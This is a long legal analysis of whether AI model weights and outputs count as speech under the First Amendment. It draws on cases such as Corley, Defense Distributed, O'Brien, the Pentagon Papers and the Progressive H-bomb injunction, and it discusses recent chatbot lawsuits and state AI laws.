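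Atkinson and colleagues object that nobody has a right to the best tool. An artist has no free-speech right to own a machine gun, they write, even if it might carve a more impressive sculpture than a chisel. The Lawfare article takes a middle position, in which tools for expression get some protection, but less than speech itself. This seems the soundest basis for protecting weights, because it rests on what people do with models. But courts would usually apply intermediate scrutiny under this approach, which gives developers much less protection than Paradis wants.

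### Whose speech a model's answer might be

A model's answers are in words, so they look like speech even to people who doubt that weights are speech, but the speaker is harder to identify. Eugene Volokh, Mark Lemley and Peter Henderson, in *Freedom of Speech and AI Output* (2023), treated output as speech when analysing its legal position. Atkinson and colleagues reply that the paper assumed output is speech without first establishing it. In their view, the First Amendment protects only what a human means to express, and a large general-purpose model produces text that no human meant.

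The developer is one possible speaker of a model's output. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein point out that ChatGPT can describe the mating behaviour of the western corn rootworm, about which OpenAI's engineers almost certainly know nothing, and can express a preference for Paul among the Beatles even when everyone at the company disagrees. Developers design these systems to produce nearly any statement, and they tend to disown the results. In its guidance for the Gemini assistant, Google states that the suggestions "don't represent Google's views". Atkinson and colleagues add that a model early in training produces gibberish, and that nobody can identify when its output would become the company's speech.

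These points are weaker where the developer has decided what the answer should be. If a company trains its model not to recommend a presidential candidate, the model's refusal reflects a human choice. Atkinson and colleagues accept that output may be speech when a developer directs the model to produce something particular, but they say a trivial filter does not turn the rest of its output into speech. At a panel held by the Congressional Internet Caucus Academy (2026), Megan Iorio of the Electronic Privacy Information Center similarly said that some of what developers do to create chatbots is expressive, and she rejected both "everything is speech" and "nothing is speech."

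A company that claims a model's output as its own speech can also be liable if that output is libelous. The activist Robby Starbuck is suing Google over false statements that he says its AI produced about him, and in July 2026 Google lost its bid to end the case, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Public figures in libel cases have to prove "actual malice", meaning that the speaker knew a statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A model has no obvious state of mind, so a plaintiff has to look elsewhere for evidence of malice. *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) calls Starbuck's theory of how to prove it "sensational".

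Nobody in this debate relies much on the idea that a model is itself a speaker. Atkinson and colleagues cite a 1983 federal appeals decision about Blackie, whose owners exhibited him as a talking cat. Because a cat is not a person, the court declined to hear a claim that the city had infringed Blackie's right to free speech.

The user has a better claim. Someone who asks a model to turn a list of complaints into a letter, corrects the draft and sends it to a newspaper has plainly spoken. Atkinson and colleagues accept this but separate producing the text from using it. They compare the text to the black armbands that students wore to protest the Vietnam War, and say that wearing the cloth was speech but manufacturing it was not. Their distinction protects the finished letter, but that protection would help the writer little if the government could freely ban using the model to draft it.

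They think the government should need more than a rational basis for a rule on outputs that would predictably stifle what people go on to say, and they settle on a weak version of intermediate scrutiny. Salib and his co-authors reach roughly the same level of scrutiny by treating models as tools. So both of the main arguments against calling outputs speech still lead to some First Amendment review.

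People who read a model's answer without publishing anything have to rely on the right to receive information. On this view, it does not matter who wrote the text, because the government would still be deciding what people may learn. Atkinson and colleagues reply that the right to receive information depends on there being a speaker. For example, a city may remove a rock from a park even if a visitor finds deep meaning in its shape.

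The comparison to a rock is poor, because people consult models about their medicines and elections. *AI and the First Amendment* (Barthold 2026) argues that AI output is speech rather than conduct, and that recognising it as speech is clearly better than letting the government decide what models may answer. Iorio is more cautious about First Amendment coverage, but also thought the largest danger was probably officials' wish to control the information and viewpoints people see. For ordinary question-and-answer use, the reader's claim is the strongest of these arguments, because it identifies a living person whom the rule harms. It helps a company that wants to export model weights less.

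In arguing that model outputs are not speech, Atkinson and colleagues wrote that generative AI cannot make significant innovations, which is no longer true. Their legal argument depends on human intent rather than a model's ability, however, so they would deny protection even to a brilliant proof if no human had intended it. A law forbidding models to criticise the government is a hard case for them. The Lawfare writers say that courts would rightly strike it down, but Atkinson and colleagues can agree only by showing that the law stifles what people would later say.

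### What courts have said so far

The best-known ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. After her 14-year-old son died by suicide in 2024, a mother sued Google and Character Technologies, which offers chatbots that play fictional characters. Her claims included wrongful death and defective design. Character Technologies moved to dismiss, arguing that the First Amendment barred all private injury claims of this kind. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech* describes this as the first motion to dismiss in any of the chatbot suits.

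On May 21, 2025, Judge Anne Conway of the federal district court in central Florida refused to dismiss the case on that ground, according to Akin Gump's *District Court Denies First Amendment Free Speech Rights for AI Chatbot* (2025). The defendants had compared their product to video games and other protected media. Conway asked how it resembled them and found that the companies "do not meaningfully advance their analogies", according to Briefly's *Are Character AI's chatbots protected speech?* She also said they "fail to articulate why words strung together by an LLM" are speech, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). She was "not prepared" to hold that the output was speech "at this stage".

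Conway also let the company assert its users' right to receive the output, according to Cheddar's *Judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots have free speech rights*. The two parts of the ruling are hard to reconcile, because she recognised a right to receive output she was not ready to call speech. Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, found the company's position odd because the company was not the listener and did not clearly claim to be the publisher.

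Free-speech advocates criticized the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory", and AEI's *Is Chatbot Output Speech?* (2025) says the ruling "misses the mark". The parties settled before the case could produce binding precedent, so *Garcia* is one trial judge's refusal to decide a poorly argued point early in a private lawsuit. A government lawyer could cite it to show that the First Amendment does not automatically cover model outputs, but the ruling does not hold that they fall outside the amendment.

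Plaintiffs in later suits have made the broader claim. In June 2026, the plaintiffs in a case over the suicide of a Gemini user told a federal judge that the model's outputs "are not speech at all", according to MLex's *Google can't hide behind First Amendment in suicide case, US plaintiffs argue* (2026). The widow of a man killed in a shooting at Florida State University makes a similar argument against OpenAI, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

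A Minnesota law came closer to testing a government ban on outputs. It forbids website operators, software developers and others to let users make realistic images that add an intimate body part to a photo of an identifiable person, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026). The AI company xAI sued in July 2026. It called the law a content-based ban on free speech and on "the tools of visual expression", according to TechSpot's *xAI loses legal battle against Minnesota nudification law*. In a brief opposing xAI's first request to halt the law, the Minnesota Attorney General's Office argued that the company had challenged the whole law at once and had effectively conceded that many of the law's applications were constitutional.

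Judge Donovan Frank denied xAI a preliminary injunction against Minnesota's AI nudification law on September 4 without deciding the First Amendment question, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). Minnesota had enacted the law in May, and Frank thought a company that really feared irreparable harm would have sued sooner, according to the Minnesota Attorney General's Office's *Judge again denies X.AI's attempt to block Minnesota's AI nudification ban* (2026). On October 2, however, the Eighth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Minnesota and six other states, blocked the law while xAI appeals. Its one-sentence order gave no reasons, according to Bot Mutiny's *Appeals Court Pauses Minnesota's AI Nudification Ban as xAI Appeals* (2026). Judges normally consider who is likely to win before granting such an injunction, so the order is mildly encouraging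 for xAI, but it doesn't show which of xAI's arguments the judges found persuasive.

In another Minnesota case in February, the same appeals court left a ban on election deepfakes in force because the challenger had waited 16 months to ask for an injunction, according to Bloomberg Law's *Minnesota Political Deepfake Ban to Stay in Place During Lawsuit* (2026). In Colorado, a judge paused enforcement of the state's AI law in April until the court could rule on xAI's request for an injunction, as NTD's *Judge Blocks Enforcement of Colorado's New AI Law* (2026) reports.

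A social media ruling from August 2026 may also matter for developers who claim to be editors. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026), which strongly disagrees with the result, reports that a federal court in San Jose treated a platform's blocking of speech as protected but its recommendations as unprotected. If judges applied that distinction to AI models, a developer might have a stronger First Amendment claim over its model's refusals than over its answers. None of these cases concerned the distribution of weights.

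### Harder examples

Printing a model's weights in a book would not change whether they are speech under either Rozenshtein's test or Paradis's, although the government let Karn export his printed code. The numbers would have the same use as before, which is what matters under Rozenshtein's test, and the file was already speech under Paradis's. A model with seven billion weights, which is small by current standards, would fill seven million pages at a thousand numbers a page. No one would read them, and a buyer could only scan the pages and run the result. A publisher who printed a volume to protest against AI regulation would have an extra argument, because Rozenshtein accepts that distributing weights can itself express a message. The First Amendment would then apply, but a restriction could still survive intermediate scrutiny.

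Tiny models are a harder case for those who deny that the First Amendment covers weights. Suppose a teacher sets a few dozen weights by hand to show students how a network can add two numbers. These weights resemble Junger's course programs, because a person wrote them to explain an idea and trained readers can follow them. The Lawfare article leaves room for such cases by saying that weights will "almost never" be expression. But the government has no reason to restrict a model that adds two numbers. If researchers learn to read large models equally well, the argument from unreadability will weaken, and opponents of coverage will have to rely on Kerr's padlock argument alone.

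Training code is ordinary source code, so *Junger* covers it, and Rozenshtein expressly excludes it from his argument against protecting weights. Paradis also thinks the First Amendment can apply to training code, but he would protect it less than weights because he classes algorithms as instructions and weights as encoded speech. Rozenshtein would therefore be more troubled by a law restricting only training code than by one restricting only weights, while Paradis would take the opposite view.

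A paper that gives a full training recipe is speech on any of these theories, even if a foreign laboratory with enough chips and data could follow it to build a dangerous model. It could still be restricted. Paradis notes that appeals courts have given the government considerable room to punish people who distribute instructions for tax evasion, drug manufacture or contract killing. But a scientific paper has much more value than a murder manual, and the government would have to defend any restriction on it as a restriction on speech.

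Suppose a political party fine-tunes an open-weight model, training it further so that it argues for the party's platform in every answer, and publishes the new weights. The objection that the developer intends no particular message would not apply. Atkinson and colleagues say that protection is more likely when people direct a model more closely, so they could accept that these answers are speech. People still could not read the weights, but a ban on this model that exempted rival models would punish the party for its opinions.

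The fine-tuned model might still be able to help someone build a weapon. If adding a viewpoint exempted it from a general rule on that capability, any developer could get the exemption with a few hours of extra training. It makes more sense to protect the party from rules aimed at its platform while holding it to the same weapons rules as everyone else.

### If weights alone are not speech

If courts decided that weights are not speech, the government could restrict copying, selling or exporting them much more easily. The First Amendment would still apply to rules on research papers and training code, and to a rule that singled out models for their political slant. It would probably also apply to a rule that forbade particular answers, since users could assert their right to receive them.

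Users could also object to losing a model altogether. Rozenshtein compares this to banning a video game, which he thinks the government may not do even though the game's object code is not protected. In 2024 he did not think this argument helped open-weight developers much, because most people used closed models or reached models over the internet and did not need the weights. The June 2026 order cut off that access for everyone who used Fable or Mythos. A court could accept his whole argument about weights and still have to consider a First Amendment claim from those users.

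Licensing laws often require developers to publish or file reports, and forcing someone to speak can also violate the First Amendment. Atkinson and colleagues think courts might treat some transparency reports as compelled speech, but note that judges are less strict about laws requiring businesses to disclose purely factual information. A duty to report safety test results would be easier to defend than a duty to endorse the government's view of the danger.

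Even under the milder review that Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein favour, a safety law could fail if officials abused it. Their examples are a regulator that rejects every safety certificate without reading it and one that deliberately sets impossibly high standards. A genuine standard that a developer cannot yet meet would be lawful, they argue, even if it kept the model off the market. They compare it to a ban on fires in a dry year, which prevents protesters from burning effigies but has nothing to do with their message.

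## Rules aimed at what a file says and at what it does

A rule against distributing software is hard to classify because the same file can teach a reader and run a machine, and the rule stops both. A ban on fires in a dry year is easier to classify, because a fire can spread whatever a protester means by it. If a court decides that a software rule is aimed at what the file teaches, the rule is content-based and usually faces strict scrutiny. The rule only has to pass the less demanding test from *United States v. O'Brien* if the court decides that it is aimed at what the file does.

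### The O'Brien test

In 1966 David O'Brien burned his draft card on the steps of a Boston courthouse to protest against the Vietnam War. A federal statute made it a crime to destroy the cards, and two years later the Supreme Court upheld his conviction. The justices assumed that burning the card was partly speech, and held that the government may burden speech incidentally if its rule meets four conditions:

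1. The government has the constitutional power to make the rule. Congress may raise armies, so it may run a draft and issue cards.
2. The rule furthers an important or substantial interest. The cards helped officials run the draft, for instance by letting men prove that they had registered. Courts set this bar low. As Lawfare notes, the Supreme Court has accepted interests as ordinary as preventing petty crime.
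3. That interest has nothing to do with suppressing expression. A missing card hampered the draft whether its owner burned it before a crowd or dropped it into a stove at home.
4. The burden on expression is no greater than the interest requires. Later decisions read this loosely, so the government need not choose the least restrictive means.

The third condition usually determines the level of scrutiny. If the harm arises only because an audience understands the message, the rule fails that condition and the court applies strict scrutiny.

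Judges can look for the government's aim in its reasons or in the wording of the rule. In 1989 the Supreme Court called the government's purpose "the controlling consideration". *Reed v. Town of Gilbert* (2015) involved a town that set different limits for political signs and signs giving directions. The Court held that a rule whose wording sorts speech by subject is content-based, even if the government's reason for it is innocent. It softened this in a 2022 case about billboards in Austin, Texas, holding that a rule is not content-based merely because an official has to read a sign to apply it.

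### Corley and the DVD code

In 1997 film studios began selling movies on DVDs scrambled so that only licensed players could show them. In September 1999 Jon Johansen, a Norwegian teenager, and two people he had met online extracted the keys from a licensed player, and Johansen wrote a program called DeCSS that unscrambled the disks. He seems to have wanted to play DVDs on Linux, an operating system with no licensed player, but the program also let anyone copy a film. That November Eric Corley, who published a magazine for hackers, wrote an online article about DeCSS and included its source and object code. He testified that a journalist has to show the evidence, and that leaving out the code would have been like printing a story about a picture without the picture.

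Eight studios sued Corley under the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids trafficking in technology designed mainly to get around such locks. Judge Lewis Kaplan ordered him to take DeCSS down and to stop knowingly linking to copies on other sites. Corley appealed, and the Second Circuit ruled against him in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001).

The appeals court agreed with Corley that code is speech when it conveys information to people. A recipe is speech even though it calls for an oven, and experienced programmers can read even object code. But a recipe has no effect until a cook reads, understands and acts on it, while a program can take effect after one click from someone who hasn't read it. The court therefore treated code as part speech and part function, and asked which part Congress had regulated.

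Corley argued that the law targeted scientific expression on one topic, how to get around the studios' encryption. The court replied that the law applied to DeCSS "solely because of its capacity to instruct a computer". It compared a ban on DeCSS to a ban on skeleton keys that open jail cells, and said the ban on keys would be content-neutral even if some keys carried a slogan.

The comparison is imperfect because a key still opens the door after its slogan is filed off, whereas DeCSS would not work without the lines that teach its method, since those same lines carry it out. The court made a better point when it said that the order applied whether or not a human could understand the code. That point is relevant to model weights, which come close to being a program that no human can understand.

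Corley had few arguments left once the court classed the law as content-neutral and applied intermediate scrutiny. The court found that protecting copyrighted films was a substantial interest unrelated to expression, and Corley had suggested no narrower way to prevent instant worldwide distribution. Congress could have punished only the people who broke the copy protection on films, but intermediate scrutiny did not require it to choose the less restrictive option.

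Kaplan ruled for the studios even though the evidence that DeCSS led to piracy was only indirect and hundreds of other sites had posted the program. He hoped his order would warn others. He also reasoned that every recipient could pass on a perfect copy, so the spread was potentially "exponential rather than linear". Officials who want to control open-weight models could use almost the same reasoning.

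### Defense Distributed's gun files

In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas group founded by Cody Wilson, test-fired a single-shot plastic pistol called the Liberator and posted the files for printing it. On May 8 the State Department warned the group that the files might be technical data under the arms export rules, in which case it needed permission to publish them. Defense Distributed took them down. By then people had downloaded them more than 100,000 times, according to *3D Printed Speech* (Huang 2022).

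Defense Distributed sued two years later, arguing that the files were speech and that the licensing rules were vague and imposed an unlawful prior restraint. The government answered that it was regulating arms exports and was not trying to control the exchange of ideas. It said that the files mostly gave instructions to a printer and that any effect on expression was incidental. It feared that untraceable guns would reach criminals and insurgents abroad.

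The trial court refused to suspend the rules while the case continued, and on September 20, 2016 a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, upheld that refusal by two votes to one. In *Defense Distributed v. United States Department of State*, Davis (2016) considered only the balance of harms and the public interest, without deciding whether Defense Distributed was likely to win, and found that the trial court had acted within its discretion in putting national security first. National Law Review's *State Department Scores Victory in 3D-Printed Guns First Amendment Battle* (2016) rightly described the holding as limited.

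Judge Edith Jones wrote a dissent longer than the majority opinion. She called the State Department's effort "pure content-based regulation" (The Washington Times, 2016) and said the government had to prove that its rule was narrowly tailored. According to Reason, she also criticised her colleagues for relying on a "vague invocation of national security interests". In March 2017 the full Fifth Circuit voted nine to five against rehearing the case.

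The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in January 2018. That July the State Department settled and agreed to let Defense Distributed publish, a reversal that Huang calls inexplicable. Twenty-one state attorneys general sued to stop the settlement, and a federal judge blocked the release of the files. Control over most such files then moved to the Commerce Department, which in 2020 kept a licence requirement for posting gun files ready to feed into a printer. The Fifth Circuit had never decided whether the State Department's rules were content-based, although Richey had found them content-neutral in Karn's encryption case.

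By then a state law had made it a crime to give an unlicensed person in New Jersey digital instructions that "may be used to program a three-dimensional printer" to make a gun or gun part. Defense Distributed challenged that law too. On February 12, 2026, a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, the appeals court for New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Delaware, ruled against Defense Distributed.

In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, Krause (2026) held that the First Amendment can cover code, but that anyone who invokes it must show that the rule burdens a use of code that communicates ideas. She told courts to consider what kind of code it is, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, what the code is for, and what it communicates, if anything. She rejected the broader rule of *Junger*, under which source code qualifies because programmers can communicate in it. She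 thought code was more like navigational charts, which other courts have treated as products, much like a compass.

Defense Distributed lost because it did not explain in its complaint which files the New Jersey law restricted or what they conveyed. It listed file formats and asserted that every file had technical, scientific, artistic and political value. It had declined the trial judge's invitation to add details. The panel therefore did not address whether the law was content-based.

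Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) says the decision improved technology companies' chances of protecting their code. That seems optimistic, because a company suing in the Third Circuit now has to prove that people use its code to exchange ideas, which it could assume under *Junger*. An AI developer there would have to identify people who use its weights that way, which few developers outside research could easily do.

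In *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, Blackman and Flores (2026) have asked the Supreme Court to take the case. They argue that a court should first decide whether the First Amendment applies, and consider a file's function only when it then weighs the government's reasons for a rule. They also say that the gun files are "mere information stores", which make nothing until someone supplies software, a machine, materials and judgement. Model weights also do nothing by themselves, but the software that runs them is free and takes little judgement to use, so this argument would help an AI developer less.

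New Jersey at first declined to respond to the petition, but it filed an opposition on November 25 after the U.S. Supreme Court asked for a response, according to the docket in *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (2026). The Court has not yet said whether it will hear the case.

### The case for calling these rules content-based

The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2015) argued in the first Defense Distributed case that the arms export rules are content-based. Those rules control technical data about weapons, so an official has to examine a document's content to decide whether it needs a licence. For example, a manual may need one if it covers rifles but not if it covers bicycles. The Cato Institute agreed, and argued that the rules would fail even intermediate scrutiny.

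On this view, the government's fear of a practical harm does not make a rule content-neutral. A ban on a pamphlet about how to derail trains is meant to protect trains, but it still depends on what the pamphlet says. If a practical motive were enough, the government could describe almost any censorship as a safety measure. The Supreme Court accepted much of this argument in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project*, where it refused to apply *O'Brien* because whether the plaintiffs could lawfully speak to terrorist groups depended on what they said.

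This argument does not necessarily undermine *Corley*, because DeCSS unscrambled films for people who learned nothing from it. A bomb recipe, by contrast, is dangerous only if somebody understands it. So it is sensible to classify these rules by whether the harm depends on a person learning something. New Jersey's law does fairly well on that test. A prosecutor can load a file into a printer and see whether a gun part comes out, and Krause noted that the law does not restrict files about firearms legislation. The State Department's rules do worse, because they also cover instructions in plain English.

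Language models are difficult because they can do harm both through what they do and through what they say. A computer can run a model's weights without anyone reading them, as it could with DeCSS, and if the model breaks into a computer network by itself, the harm doesn't depend on anyone learning from it. But if a model explains how to grow a pathogen, the harm depends on a user who understands the explanation and follows it.

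### A ban based on computing power

Suppose Congress banned the release of weights from any model trained with more than a set amount of computing. California's Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, used a similar threshold to decide which developers had safety duties. If a court held that weights are not speech, the ban would probably need only a rational basis. If the court held or assumed that they are speech, it would probably treat the ban as content-neutral and apply intermediate scrutiny, because the ban would depend on the number of arithmetic operations used in training, whether the model was trained on poetry or malware.

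Paradis would apply strict scrutiny. He compares limits on a language model's size to a law on the resolution or colour range of images. But a cap on the resolution of all images, whatever they show, would look a lot like a limit on loudspeaker volume, which courts treat as content-neutral.

A developer would do better to argue that computing power is a stand-in for knowledge. Under *Reed*, even a neutrally worded rule is content-based if the government cannot justify it without referring to what the speech conveys. If the congressional hearings had dealt only with models that explain how to make weapons, a judge might decide that the threshold was meant to restrict those explanations. The developer could also argue that the ban singled out the few companies able to train such models. That argument has been weaker since *TikTok v. Garland*, in which the Supreme Court applied intermediate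 scrutiny and upheld a law that named a single platform.

The neutral wording would make the rule harder for the government to defend at the last step of *O'Brien*. A computing threshold covers large models that are harmless and misses small ones that are dangerous, so it may burden much more speech than necessary. The California bill reduced this problem by letting developers certify that a model lacked certain hazardous capabilities. Such an exception makes the rule fit the danger better, but it requires someone to decide what the model can do.

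### A ban based on a cyberattack test

A ban on releasing the weights of models that score above a set level on a cyberattack test would fit the danger more closely. Salib, Bloomfield and Rozenshtein argue in Lawfare that rules on hazardous capabilities are aimed at what weights do, and *Corley* supports that view. Intermediate scrutiny is again the likelier test, though this is less certain.

Whether a rule is content-based could depend on how the test is designed. Examiners could let the model loose on a practice network and have a program record whether it got in, which would measure what the model does. They could instead ask it several hundred questions about malware and mark the answers, but that would measure what it could teach. A judge could reasonably call a ban that relies on the questions content-based, since an encyclopedia with a good chapter on malware would also score well.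 The developer might add that a ban using either test would press companies to remove writing about hacking from their training data, since that is an obvious way to lower the score.

Even a judge who classed the ban as neutral might hesitate to uphold it. DeCSS had a single function, but a general model that can break into networks can also draft letters, teach chemistry and help defenders find flaws. The ban would keep all of those uses from people who want to run the model themselves. The developer would argue that it could train the model to refuse to carry out attacks before releasing it, and the government would reply that users with the weights can undo that training. If the evidence supported the government's reply, the ban would have a good chance of surviving.

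### A rule that a model must refuse certain questions

A rule might require hosted models to refuse questions about making nerve agents, for example. Because the rule singles out a subject and addresses a harm that usually depends on what a user learns, it would probably be content-based and face strict scrutiny, at least in a court that recognised users' right to receive the answers. The government could easily show a compelling interest in preventing chemical attacks, but it would have more trouble defending a broadly worded rule that also stopped a model from explaining how the antidotes work.

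The Lawfare article would apply the milder test it favours for model outputs in general. It adds that the government may restrict even protected speech that is integral to a crime or materially helps foreign terrorists. But that exception would not cover every forbidden question, because many people asking would be students, journalists or doctors with no crime in mind.

Paradis would give the strictest review to limits on a model's size, even though they mention no subject. He would allow more room for rules of this kind, which do mention one, because of the court decisions on instructions for crimes. This is nearly the reverse of what the usual distinction suggests.

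An earlier Second Circuit case, *Commodity Futures Trading Commission v. Vartuli* (2000), suggests a way to separate the parts of a refusal rule aimed at function from those aimed at content. The defendants sold a program that told customers when to buy and sell currency contracts, and urged them to obey it "with no second-guessing". The court held that the program's instructions were not protected speech when customers followed them mechanically, but said they might well be speech for a customer who treated them as advice. By the same reasoning, a ban on producing attack code that another program runs immediately would be aimed at function, while a ban on explaining the attack to a person would be aimed at content. A model can easily do both in one answer, so a legislature that wanted the milder test would do better to forbid models from carrying out attacks than from discussing them.

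## Prior restraint: orders and licences that come before publication

How strictly a court reviews a rule depends largely on the rule's aim, but judges also consider whether it takes effect before or after publication. The government might lawfully prosecute a developer for publishing a file even if it had failed to get an order forbidding publication.

### Near v. Minnesota and the troopship exception

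English printers once needed a licence from official censors. After that system ended in 1695, lawyers came to define freedom of the press as the absence of such licensing. William Blackstone, the best-known English legal writer of the eighteenth century, held that this freedom consisted in "laying no previous restraints upon publications", and that anyone who published something unlawful could be punished afterwards.

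The U.S. Supreme Court built on Blackstone in *Near v. Minnesota* (1931). Jay Near published *The Saturday Press*, a Minneapolis paper that claimed a Jewish gangster ran the city's gambling and that the chief of police took graft. A Minnesota law let judges shut down a "malicious, scandalous and defamatory" newspaper as a public nuisance. After nine issues, the county attorney, whom the paper had accused of ignoring the rackets, obtained an injunction against further publication of that kind under any name. If Near resumed his attacks on officials, he risked up to a year in jail for contempt unless he could convince a judge that his charges were true and that he had printed them with good motives.

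Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes called this "the essence of censorship" and struck down the law as applied to such charges. The officials could still sue Near for libel. Hughes accepted that some advance restraints might be lawful, such as a wartime order against publishing "the sailing dates of transports or the number and location of troops". He did not need the example to decide the case, but lawyers have argued about it ever since. Sailing dates are a simpler case than most secrets, because an enemy can act on one at once and the public can debate the war without knowing it.

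There are also practical reasons to distrust prior restraint. Someone who disobeys an injunction usually cannot escape punishment by later showing that it was wrongly issued. Justice Thurgood Marshall noted in 1971 that officials may find it easier to enforce a contempt order than to convince a jury. But punishment after publication can silence people too, so the practical difference between the two is smaller than the legal one. Hughes quoted a nineteenth-century treatise warning that press freedom would be "a mockery and a delusion" if the authorities could punish harmless publications. A developer facing ten years in prison might keep a model off the internet as surely as one facing an injunction.

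### The Pentagon Papers

In 1967 Defense Secretary Robert McNamara commissioned a secret history of American involvement in Vietnam. Daniel Ellsberg, who had worked on the 47-volume history, copied it for the *New York Times*, and the paper began publishing on June 13, 1971, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *New York Times Co. v. United States*. The government sued the *Times* and then the *Washington Post*, and courts held up publication while they considered the cases. On June 30 the U.S. Supreme Court ruled six to three for the newspapers in *New York Times Co. v. United States* (1971).

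In an unsigned opinion of three paragraphs, the Court held that the government carried a heavy burden and had not met it. The justices did not agree on what would have met it, and all nine wrote separately.

Hugo Black thought courts could never stop the publication of news. William Douglas joined him, but left open what Congress might do after declaring war. William Brennan would have required proof that publication "must inevitably, directly, and immediately" cause something comparable to endangering a troopship at sea before a court could issue even a temporary order. He accepted that the exception might extend in peacetime to information that would set off a nuclear war.

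Potter Stewart believed the government was right to want some of the documents kept secret, but he voted for the newspapers because he could not say that disclosure would "surely result in direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. Byron White joined Stewart's opinion and wrote his own. White was confident that publication would do substantial harm, but he would not approve an injunction without guidance from Congress. Marshall objected that Congress had refused in 1917 and again in 1957 to outlaw disclosures like these, and that judges should not make the law Congress had rejected.

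John Harlan, writing for the three dissenters, would have had judges check only that the dispute fell within the President's power over foreign relations and that the responsible Cabinet secretary had personally found that disclosure would do irreparable harm. Chief Justice Warren Burger also complained that the case had moved too fast for any judge to learn all the facts.

Only Stewart and White adopted the test in Stewart's sentence, though lawyers often quote it as the Court's own, as Mark and Scher do in their study of AI regulation. But Black, Douglas and Brennan would have demanded at least as much, so five justices in that case would have refused an injunction on any weaker showing.

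It is less clear how those five would have voted if Congress had authorised the injunction. The government relied on no statute in 1971, which troubled White and Marshall a good deal. Stewart also said that courts would have to consider such a law if Congress passed one. Those three and the three dissenters, six justices in all, might have looked more kindly on a carefully limited statute. A President who tried, without a statute, to block a model's release would be in a much weaker position than one enforcing an act of Congress.

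### The hydrogen bomb article

Eight years later the government did have a statute, the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts "all data" on the design and manufacture of nuclear weapons and allows the government to seek an injunction against disclosure. The information is "born secret", meaning the restriction applies from the moment someone works it out, even if that person is a private citizen with no access to government files.

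Howard Morland, a freelance writer, wrote "The H-Bomb Secret: How We Got It, Why We're Telling It" for *The Progressive*, a small political magazine. In February 1979 the magazine sent the article to the Department of Energy to have its accuracy checked. Officials replied that much of it was secret and offered to help rewrite those parts. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.* (1979), federal district judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction against publishing the technical passages. He found that the article explained concepts nobody had published before. He doubted that it was a do-it-yourself guide, since "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement", but thought it could save a medium-sized country some time by helping it avoid dead ends. He saw no reason the public needed the technical details to debate nuclear policy.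 He also distinguished the case from that of the Pentagon Papers, which were historical and whose publication no specific statute had forbidden.

Warren then weighed what he called the "disparity of risk" between two possible mistakes. Wrongly silencing the magazine would seriously infringe its rights, but that mistake could be corrected later, whereas wrongly letting it publish might "pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation for us all".

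The comparison is flawed because a large enough imagined disaster would outweigh the right to publish anything, however unlikely the disaster was. Warren had found only that the article might help some country build a bomb sooner, which is serious but far less so than annihilation. Brennan would probably not have called that harm inevitable or immediate. Warren thought the harm met Stewart's test, which he correctly attributed to two justices.

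*The Progressive* asked Warren to lift the injunction after learning that two government weapons reports had been on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library for several years. Both sides agreed that one of them revealed all three key concepts. Warren refused in a second *Progressive* opinion (June 1979). He held that the reports were not in the public domain because officials had released them by mistake, and he could not tell whether foreign agents had read them.

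A *Milwaukee Sentinel* reporter, Joe Manning, had spent a week in public libraries and published his own account of how such weapons work. The magazine's editor said in a recording from MPR (1979) that the court order barred him even from saying whether Manning's account was accurate. Warren thought Manning's account was too vague to matter. Mark and Scher recount that another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, then printed a letter containing the information. The government gave up, and *The Progressive* ran the article in November 1979, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The restraint had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No appeals court ever ruled on it, so the strongest precedent for blocking dangerous technical information is one trial judge's preliminary ruling.

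An injunction binds only the people it names and those who act with them, so it could not stop Manning from going to the library. Model weights are easier to keep secret in this respect, because nobody can reconstruct a particular model's weights from published sources. But another developer can train a model with similar abilities, and if that developer publishes its weights, an injunction against the first developer will achieve very little.

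### Injunctions, licences and later punishment

The government has to persuade a judge before it gets an injunction. Under a licensing scheme, nobody in the field may publish until an official agrees, and a speaker whose application goes unanswered has to sue. An "is informed" letter falls between the two because, like an injunction, it names one company, but it needs no judge's approval.

| | Injunction | Licence requirement | Later punishment |
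|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides first | A judge | An official | A court, usually with a jury |
| Who has to act | The government sues | The speaker applies | The government prosecutes |
| When the public sees the material | After the court refuses or lifts the order | After the official approves | Before any trial |
| What happens to someone who publishes anyway | Punishment for contempt, usually even if the order was wrong | Prosecution, with the chance to argue that the scheme is unconstitutional | Prosecution, with the chance to argue that the law is unconstitutional |

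A publisher that defeats a request for an injunction is free to publish, but the government may still be able to prosecute it. Justice White stressed this in 1971, pointing to a statute that makes it a crime to publish classified information about American codes. He wrote that he would have "no difficulty" upholding convictions on facts that would not justify an injunction.

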